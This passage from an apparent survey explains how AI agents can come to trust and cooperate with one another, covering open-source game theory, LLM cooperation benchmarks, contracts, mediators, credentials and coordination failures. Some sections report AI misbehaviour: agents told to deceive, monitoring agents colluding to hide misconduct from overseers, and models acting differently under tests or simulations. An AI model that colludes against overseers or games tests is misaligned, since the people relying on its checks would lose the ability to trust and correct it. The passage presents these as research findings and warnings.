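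Tennenholtz proved a more general result for games with any number of players. Programs can sustain any outcome that the players could produce by choosing independently, including at random, as long as each player's average payoff is at least the minimum the others could hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. The outcome can be unfair. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 80% of the time, their average payoffs are 1.6 and 2.2, and a pair of programs could enforce that split by defecting against any program that departs from it.

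The weakness of these programs is that they compare text. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs will defect if one contains an extra comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it would cover only programs the programmer already knew about.

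### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which bases its choice on what the other program does rather than how its code is written. FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as the axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

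When FairBot meets another FairBot, they cooperate. This outcome is harder to predict, because each will cooperate only after proving that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and both searches must fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Under this theorem, any system of axioms that can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P itself. A reliable system can therefore never prove that statement for a false P. This is surprising because the statement sounds like something a reliable system should accept for every P, true or false.

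For the two FairBots, let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
2. Step 1 follows from FairBot's code, so the axioms can prove it. They therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

The same argument does not work for defection, because FairBot defects when its search fails, not when it finds a proof of defection.

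The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P is true". If L had a proof, the system could check that proof and combine it with L to get a proof of P. By the theorem's assumption, P would then be true. So if L has a proof, P is true. This is L itself, so the system has proved L. Since L has a proof, P follows.

FairBots don't need identical code to cooperate, and they can use different systems of axioms, within limits. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

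### Proofs short enough for a computer

A real computer can't search through proofs of every length, so Critch limited FairBot to proofs of fewer than k characters. The proof that Löb's theorem guarantees might be longer than that, so Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. It shows that two FairBots still cooperate if k is large enough, though both defect if k is too small. Programs with different code and different limits also cooperate, provided that each one is sure to cooperate when it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

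FairBot therefore always finishes, but it is impractical to run. Even with an alphabet of only ten symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 characters. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call the search computationally impractical. They proved theorems about how such programs would play instead of running them.

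### Running the other program

An easier way to learn what a program will do is to run it. If both programs try this, however, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved the problem with a small amount of randomness. The ε-grounded FairBot works as follows:

- with probability ε, cooperate at once;
- otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and copy what it does.

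When two of these programs play each other, each run has a probability ε of ending the chain. The chain lasts more than n runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, and its average length is 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the average is ten runs, and only about 0.5% of chains go beyond 50. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the choice of the run after it, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

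A program that always defects scores 3 against the ε-grounded FairBot with probability ε, and 1 otherwise. Its average is

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

When ε is below one half, this is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. At ε = 0.1, it scores 1.2.

Defecting some of the time doesn't help either. Suppose a program cooperates with probability x. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability y = ε + (1 − ε)x. With these payoffs, a player's average score is 1 + 2y − x, because the other's cooperation is worth 2 to it and its own costs 1. Substituting for y gives

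1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x,

which rises with x if ε is below one half. The best response is to cooperate every time. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), where the payoffs are 3, 0, 4 and 1, it is two thirds.

A smaller ε makes defection less profitable but lengthens the chain. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post with the program in a few lines of Python, mentions long running times as a weakness. At ε = 0.01, the average chain has 100 runs. If each run took a language model a minute, a decision would take 100 minutes on average.

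### More players and mixed methods

With three players, the simulations may never end. Each program stops at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others, so each run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. When ε is below one half, that average is more than one, and the probability q that the process ever ends is the smaller solution of q = ε + (1 − ε)q², which is q = ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1, q is one in nine.

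In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain why simulating one randomly chosen player is not a full solution. If the first program finds that the second defects, it can't tell whether the second is cheating or punishing the third for cheating, so it can't determine which one to punish.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε determines how many levels of simulation to run, and each program passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so they stop sooner. With this shared list, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit it to. They also proved that, without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

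Independent developers might choose different methods, so it matters whether programs that use proofs can cooperate with programs that use simulation. Oesterheld proved in 2022 that they can. The ε-grounded FairBot copies its opponent's action, so it provably cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot will. It is therefore provable that "if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then it cooperates", and by Löb's theorem it is provable that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. PrudentBot also cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, but only if PrudentBot tolerates the probability ε that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a constant defector. The program that cooperates only with its own copies defects against all three.

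### Language models as programmers

A program can analyse another without human help by using proofs or simulations, but ordinary programmers have found such analysis hard to write. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models would probably score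 higher.

The researchers then had agents running on the Kimi K2 model write the programs. Two agents each submitted a program, and the programs played ten rounds with access to each other's code. Each agent then read its opponent's program and rewrote its own. Each experiment ran this cycle ten times. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

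The deceptive agents and the plain maximisers exploited the cooperative agents moderately, but the deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. In a simulation where the more successful types spread, a population playing the prisoner's dilemma could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour, the plain maximisers took over.

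The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon moved to simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the other player's moves and don't need to read its code. Much of the cooperation probably came from playing repeatedly. The experiment shows that language models can read and write such programs, but it is weaker evidence that reading code would make them cooperate in a single encounter.

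### Strategies in plain English

Glass used short English documents as strategies instead of code. In the August 2026 game, one player, the dictator, had 60 units and could either share them equally or take them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' documents and applied the dictator's strategy. Each of the nine strategies played as dictator against all nine, including itself. Five of these strategies show the range of results.

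| Strategy | Rule for the dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with me | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those who share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat the other as it would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

Conditional strategies took the first seven places. However, the dictator lost only 0.68 points by sharing, while the other player gained 3.43, because Glass assumed that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. When Glass varied the payoffs, conditional sharing kept winning as long as two equal shares were worth more in total than the whole amount held by one player.

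When Mirror meets Mirror, the rule is circular, so it is consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. Löb's theorem settles the outcome for FairBot, but here it depended on the judge, which chose sharing. The results could therefore have depended on one model's interpretation. When Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judge the same 81 decisions, they agreed with the first judge on 97.5% and 96.3% of them, respectively.

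Well-meaning strategies sometimes failed to cooperate even when they could read each other's intentions. The Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both reward cooperators and punish takers, but they took from each other because they treat Generous differently. The coalition punishes Generous for supporting takers, and Chivalry punishes anyone who mistreats Generous.

The game also made misrepresentation impossible, because the judge carried out the document as written. Outside the game, a model's description of its own strategy would be another self-report, and models are poor at predicting their own general tendencies.

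### How much transparency does cooperation need?

In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues put the theory of FairBot and similar programs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also answered an open question about what happens when FairBot meets a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other. The same swap turns any proof about one program into an equally long proof about the other, so the two programs must make opposite choices. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must defect while the trusting program cooperates.

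The researchers then studied a prisoner's dilemma with eight available programs, including FairBot. They simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. When programs could read each other completely, all of these populations ended in full cooperation. FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

Real agents usually know less than this about each other, so Duclaux and colleagues gave programs a partial signal of which opponent they faced. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80% and the signal reflected how programs behaved, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable and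 every simulated population reached it. When the required probability was 50%, a transparency of 0.14 was enough.

The exact thresholds apply only to these eight programs. A few outcomes also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem concerning the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold.

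Duclaux and colleagues present this as a warning. Some safety methods have one AI agent check another's work or argue against it. If both agents would prefer to hide their misconduct, but each would gain by reporting the other, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means colluding against the people who rely on them. More transparency between the agents could then make people less safe. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers control how much such agents can learn about each other. They expect the effect to appear in the most capable language models but did not test any.

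### Is that the code that will run?

A dishonest player could show FairBot's code and then run a program that defects. In Tennenholtz's version this can't happen, because the shared computer runs the same file that the other program reads. Two companies whose agents run on their own servers have no such guarantee.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the only stable outcomes in which each player settles on a single program are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

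Imperfect detection may still be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a cheat scores 3 if the substitution goes unnoticed and 1 if the other program detects it and defects. If the probability of detection is d, cheating scores 3 − 2d on average, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation when d is above one half. But detection has to cover how the program behaves in the real interaction. A program tested on a set of examples may still behave differently on everything else, and some language models already behave differently when they learn what a test measures.

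### Reading a neural network

Even the right file may be of little use if it contains a large neural network. Its code is mostly billions of numbers, and Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the network's output may be difficult or impossible.

A program can predict what a network will do by simulating it, even without understanding how the network works. But the network's owner has to let others run it, and the network must not be able to distinguish the simulation from the real encounter. If it can, it may cooperate in the simulation and defect afterwards.

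*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies simple learners that are closer to neural networks than FairBot is. Each player has one adjustable number. Raising it increases the player's own chance of cooperating, and increases the other player's chance by γ times as much. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number to increase its own payoff. With the payoffs used here, a small increase in a player's cooperation directly lowers its payoff by 1 unit and raises it by 2γ through the other player's response, so from a neutral start the players move towards cooperation when γ is above one half. The ε-grounded FairBot satisfies the same condition, because it responds to the other's cooperation with strength 1 − ε.

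When the players also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, those that began with a strong response came to cooperate, but those that began with none did not do so reliably. Letting neural networks read each other's numbers may therefore achieve little unless their designers also build in a response to those numbers.

Another option, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used, is for a language model to write a short program that acts on its behalf. The other side can read that program even if it can't read the model. This suits decisions that fit into a few explicit rules, such as whether to share storage with a partner that shares its own. It would not help much if the program had to call the language model for each difficult judgement, because the program's behaviour would then depend on a model that nobody can read.

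## Can contracts, mediators and credentials stand in for trust?

Reading an agent's code or its record improves the estimate of p, the probability that it will do what the trustor expects. Another approach is to lower the threshold that p has to exceed, L/(G + L). In the backup example, with a gain G of 10 and a loss L of 40, the threshold was 0.8. If the backup agent's owner agrees to pay 30 for a false report, the loss falls to 10 and the threshold to 0.5. A payment of 40 would lower the threshold to zero, and the assistant could rely on a stranger as long as it could count on the payment.

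### Punishment without an enforcer

Repeated play can deter defection without outside help. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both follow a rule called grim trigger, under which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects in every later round.

With the payoffs used earlier, a player who keeps cooperating can expect a total of

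2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 3 once and 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7.

The threat works only if the players can recognise each other, so an agent that can return under a new name can escape it. Under grim trigger, a single accidental defection ends cooperation permanently. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the value of δ.

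### A contract that removes the guesswork

A contract can make cooperation worthwhile in a single round. Say both players agree beforehand that a lone defector will pay the cooperator 2. The payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now yields 2 and defecting yields 1, whatever the other player does, so a player can cooperate without predicting the other's choice. Any payment above 1 has this effect, because defecting originally gained a player 1.

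However, somebody has to collect the payment. If they collect it with probability q, cooperating is better when 2q exceeds 1, so enforcement has to work more than half the time. Raising the payment from 2 to 10 would lower that threshold to one time in ten, but would make a mistaken verdict five times as costly.

### A mediator that plays for both sides

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mediator as a third party that may act for any agent that agrees to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can announce that it will cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Each player then has three options, with these payoffs:

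| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating to the mediator never does worse than either alternative, and it does better than both if the other player delegates too. This works like Tennenholtz's program that cooperates only with copies of itself, except that the players have to trust the mediator instead of reading each other's code.

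Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game has a mediator that achieves the best total payoff while giving every player a reason to join. In more complicated games nobody knows in advance what rule the mediator should follow, so Ivanov and colleagues trained one by trial and error alongside the agents. When they rewarded the mediator only for the total payoff, some agents refused to join, either because the mediator sacrificed their interests or because they could exploit those who had joined. The researchers fixed this by adding constraints that made joining worthwhile for each agent.

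*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a gentler mediator. Agents that delegate to it also submit the action they would otherwise take, and it looks for the best total result that leaves none of them worse off than those actions would. In simulations, many more agents delegated to it than to a mediator that punished those that didn't delegate. When the mediator did not know the agents' true payoffs, they stopped delegating, and so did better than they would have under a central planner they could not refuse.

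### Six models, four dilemmas

In theory, repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can all sustain full cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested how well they work for language models. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without written reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points, and the researchers matched the models in every combination. They used four games:

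- the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above;
- a public goods game, in which three players each decide whether to contribute one unit to a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally, so a contributor gets back only half a unit of its own contribution;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, both receive the lower price, and the cheaper seller then gains 2 while the dearer one loses 2;
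- a trust game in which the investor and the trustee choose at the same time.

In the repeated games, the probability of another round was 0.8 and agents saw the last three rounds. In the reputation games, partners changed every round and each agent saw its new partner's record. In one version, it also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. In the mediator and contract games, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the agents voted, and they played under the winning proposal.

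The table puts the average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
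| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned in writing. The exception was GPT-4o, from 2024, which cooperated about half the time, though only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Contracts and mediators worked best on average, though repetition did slightly better in the trust game. Contracts did better than mediators, but much of that lead came from the public goods game.

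Repetition lost most of its effect when partners varied. The models defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they did not reward good conduct, and cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no record. A longer record lowered cooperation further, even though it can distinguish a cheat from an agent that was punishing a cheat. Part of the reason may be that the agents in CoopEval saw only a list of actions, without commentary. Zhu and colleagues had seen cooperation fall sharply when they replaced gossip with bare numbers.

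The last column comes from a calculation in which models that scored well became more common over 1,000 steps. This selection removed the remaining cooperators when there was no mechanism, but with repetition, mediators or contracts it removed the models that cooperated badly, and the survivors reached almost full cooperation. No model learned anything. The result shows which of these six would prosper, and it suggests that cooperation can survive competition when the rules reward cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the calculation for reputation, because a player's result depended on a changing series of partners.

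One good proposal was usually enough, since everyone could vote for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which explains most of the gap between mediators and contracts. But in a simpler game, where players only had to coordinate on the better of two stable outcomes, contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because they complicated an easy decision.

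Contracts also redistributed the gains. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Each match-up ran only three times, so the averages across models are more reliable than any single model's score. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Enforcement was guaranteed because the software applied every contract and followed every mediator's rule exactly.

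### Contracts that agents negotiate

In CoopEval, agents knew every possible outcome when they proposed a contract. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested a less clear-cut situation. Two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step, and each began with chips of mostly one colour. They could promise to pay for each other's later steps, but these promises were not binding. Averaged over six models, agents did not keep 32% of their promises, either by choice or because they lacked the chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

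The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before they moved. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into code, both players approved it, and the software transferred the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the conversation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded one and 46% with one in ordinary language.

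Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four chips from each other, so they had to arrange the rest as they went along. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further deals as players with the other kind, and when they turned a deal down, they nearly always cited the contract. An incomplete contract therefore did harm by making further cooperation seem unnecessary.

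On boards where one player could finish alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. When contracts transferred points instead of chips, only one player received anything on 39% of these boards. Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once per board and never paired different models, so the experiment doesn't show how a strong negotiator would treat a weak one.

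### What an agent can show a stranger

Contracts work best when somebody can check what happened. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six kinds of evidence and assurance that agents can offer one another: reputation, self-descriptions, credentials, proofs, money at stake and limits on what the agent can do.

| What the agent offers | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
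|---|---|---|
| A description of itself | What its operator chose to state | Whether any of it is true |
| A credential signed by a third party | That the issuer vouched for it at some point | How it behaves now, and how careful the issuer was |
| A digital signature on a record | Which key signed it, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the record is true |
| A hardware attestation | Which program a machine is running, if the hardware is secure | Whether the program acts well |
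| A zero-knowledge proof | That a specified computation gave the stated result, without revealing the data | Whether it was the right computation |
| Money at stake | That its owner will pay if somebody proves a fault | Whether anyone will detect the fault |
| Hard limits on its actions | That some kinds of harm are out of its reach, if the limits hold | What it will do within the limits |

Current standards combine several of these mechanisms. Google's A2A, which lets agents from different organisations exchange messages, relies on each agent's description of itself, called an agent card, and leaves most checking to the companies that use the standard. AP2, a payments standard from Google, PayPal and others, requires a signed mandate recording what a user has authorised, such as a spending limit. The mandate can prove that the user approved a purchase of up to $200, but not that the agent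 chose the right product.

Hardware attestation verifies whether the code on display is the code that will run, which programs such as FairBot can't check. A protected part of the processor signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded. But this doesn't make a large neural network any easier to predict.

Independent validators can also check an agent's work. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* allows for validators who repeat the work and lose a deposit if they report falsely. According to Xiong and colleagues, this part of the standard had not launched on any of the three blockchains they studied by mid-May 2026.

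### How large a deposit?

Suppose an agent's owner would gain g by cheating, and an adjudicator would detect the cheating and seize a deposit B with probability q. Cheating loses money on average when qB > g, so the deposit must exceed g/q. If the owner would gain 100 by cheating and the adjudicator detects a quarter of cases, the deposit must exceed 400. Hu and Rong point out that large deposits favour rich participants, and that no deposit stops an attacker who is willing to lose it to cause damage.

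In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, a deposit affects willingness more than ability. It gives the owner of an unreliable backup agent a reason to replace the agent, but it doesn't make tonight's backup any better.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how a deposit might work. The agent that accepts a task pays the deposit into escrow, where neither side can touch it. The task counts as successful unless the client objects within a fixed period and puts up a matching sum. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. A fault discovered after that period can damage only the agent's reputation. This is a serious gap for backups because the owner may not discover that a copy is useless until a disk fails months later. A test restoration before the deadline would catch the fault while the deposit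 was still available.

### Authority that grows with evidence

Limiting an agent's actions reduces the loss L, so the required p falls even if nothing is known about the agent. An assistant that can move files but not delete them requires less trust than one that can do both. Limits also make the agent less useful, which is a reason to relax them as evidence of its reliability accumulates.

Hu and Rong propose four levels of safeguards, which increase with the stakes. At the lowest level, an agent that only reads public information needs little more than a description of itself. An agent that makes small, reversible payments needs signed instructions and a small deposit. High-stakes actions require proofs and a deposit or insurance that matches the worst possible loss, and a good reputation cannot replace them. At the highest level, where lives may depend on the result, people must also supervise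 the agent, and it must be unable to override certain limits. A draft internet standard, the IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), instead ties authority to identity. An agent could qualify to handle financial transactions by, for example, showing that its organisation controls the internet domain it claims. That helps establish whom to sue but gives little information about how well the agent works.

Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent that hands part of a task to another should pass on only the permissions that part requires. If the file assistant is allowed to read and delete a whole archive, the backup agent it uses should be able to read one folder and delete nothing. They also propose that permissions should expire with the task, and that a sudden drop in an agent's reputation should cancel them along the entire chain of delegation.

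If A hires B and B hires C, A claims its losses from B, and B claims from C. In long chains, Tomašev and colleagues want points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. They also accept that small, low-risk tasks should skip most of these steps, since negotiating and checking could cost more than the task is worth. Both these proposals and Hu and Rong's levels are designs, presented without experiments to show how much harm they would prevent.

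### Who enforces?

A company can enforce rules on its own agents because it controls their accounts and permissions. Enforcing rules between strangers requires an authority both sides accept. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) argues that SAGA, a system in which a central provider enforces policy, is strong within one organisation but depends on a trusted party that an open network lacks.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, propose a system in which regulators oversee the agents. Agents sign records of their prompts, tool use and results, and send them to a database that the regulators run. A shared ledger stores a short fingerprint of each batch so that nobody can change the records unnoticed, and code on the ledger seizes deposits and withdraws permissions after a ruling. But as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, a signature cannot guarantee that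 a record is truthful. The backup agent could still sign a false report of success, and the ledger would preserve it.

Hu and Rong call hard limits "a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it". That also describes the contract in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can cooperate without any expectation about the other player. But the player still needs an expectation about enforcement, since q has to exceed one half. The contract therefore replaces trust in the other player with trust in whoever judges and collects. This is an improvement when one well-known enforcer serves thousands of strangers, because its record is much easier to check than theirs, but not when the enforcer is another language model that nobody has tested.

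The law does not yet stand in for trust. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, a November 2026 overview, defers legal liability to separate treatment and leaves open whether verification and limited delegation can make autonomous agents trustworthy.

Even a perfect enforcer can apply only the terms the parties wrote. If the file assistant agrees to pay for "a complete copy", the backup agent can deliver every file in encrypted form, lose the key and still collect its fee. To prevent that, the assistant has to foresee the problem and ask for a copy it can restore. If it can't foresee a problem, it still depends on the backup agent to act as the contract intended.

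## What happens when many machines must work together?

Contracts, mediators and deposits mostly deal with the temptation to betray other agents. Agents that share a goal don't have this temptation, but they can still fail to coordinate if they guess wrong about what the others will do. In the prisoner's dilemma and most of the CoopEval games, by contrast, a player who predicts the others correctly is still tempted not to cooperate.

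Suppose two agents have to move a company's records to a new server by Monday. One has to copy the records, and the other has to redirect the company's programs to the new server. Each agent can do either job but doesn't have time for both.

| | Other copies | Other redirects |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Redirect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If each agent expects the other to copy the files, both redirect the programs, and on Monday the programs look for files that nobody has moved. Let p be the probability that the other agent copies. Redirecting succeeds with probability p and copying with probability 1 − p, so an agent should redirect when p is above one half. Both agents followed this rule, and their only mistake was predicting that the other would copy.

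Copies of the same program are especially prone to this failure, because they tend to make the same choice when they have the same information. If both notice the clash and change jobs, they clash again. If each picks a job at random, each attempt has an even chance of dividing the work, so they need two attempts on average. A rule such as "the agent whose name comes first in the alphabet copies the files" solves the problem at once, but only if both agents know it.

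### Teaming up with strangers

In 2010 Peter Stone and colleagues challenged AI researchers to build an agent that works well with teammates it has never worked with before, without agreeing on a strategy first. They called this ad hoc teamwork. They proposed testing such an agent by placing it in many randomly chosen teams and comparing the results with those of another agent placed in the same teams.

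One approach is to infer the partner's type from its actions. The agent starts with a list of possible types and a prediction of how each would behave, then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(type | actions) ∝ P(type) × Π P(action | state, type),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and Π multiplies the probabilities of all the actions so far. Suppose a new partner is equally likely to be a copier or a redirector, and it begins by listing the files on the old server. If copiers do this 80% of the time and redirectors 20%, the probability that the partner is a copier rises to 80%. A second action that is equally telling raises it to 94%. During the 2010s, Samuel Barrett and colleagues used this approach in simulated robot football, with models of earlier teammates serving as the types.

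The method may leave the agent confident in a wrong type if the partner's real type is missing from the list. Watching also takes time, and two agents that each wait for the other to reveal its plan may never start.

A different approach is to train agents that don't depend on private conventions. Agents often learn by playing with copies of themselves, and the copies can settle on arbitrary habits that no outsider shares. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hengyuan Hu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They earn 1 if they both pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers.

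An agent that trains with its own copy will settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1. But a separately trained agent will probably have settled on another, and the two would match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Other-Play instead chooses strategies π₁ and π₂ to maximise

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the team's score and φ randomly relabels the parts of the game that are interchangeable, in this case the nine levers. A habit of pulling lever 3 is useless when the partner's lever 3 might be anyone's lever 7. The tenth lever is the only one that the relabelling leaves alone, so both agents choose it and earn 0.9, even if they have never met. The method also improved play between separately trained agents in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. However, its designers have to know which parts of the game are interchangeable, and the partner has to have learned in a similar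 way.

Language models have changed this problem because they can tell a stranger what they intend to do and have learned many human conventions from text. Whether they use these advantages depends on the model. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested whether agents would use shared notes to coordinate without being told to. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 did so in all 50 of their valid trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 40, while one of Google's Pro models never did. Model size predicted this poorly, since OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano coordinated in 45 of 49 trials and a larger Anthropic model did not coordinate where Haiku had.

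The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything in the store, not in whether they used what they read there. In the main study, no pair succeeded without coordinating. Some of the coordination rates are unstable. GPT-5.4 mini coordinated in 26 of 49 trials in the original experiment but in only 7 of 28 when the researchers repeated it.

### How teams of language models fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 recorded runs of seven systems in which several language-model agents worked together. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. For example, agents repeated finished steps, ignored one another's input, or failed to ask when an instruction was unclear. Clearer roles and better checks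 helped, but many failures remained.

The agents in those systems shared a workspace and a common organiser. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the list of failures to agents that have different owners and keep their information private. Some of the old failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, disappear because these agents have no shared history. But there are new ones. Other agents may not discover that an agent has the skill a task needs, or the choice of partner may depend on how a request is worded.

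*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured what a team loses by splitting up its work. Each of its 652 tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same software project. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works in its own copy of the code, but it can message its partner at any time. At the end, software merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The features are compatible, though in 77.3% of the tasks the reference solutions change overlapping code.

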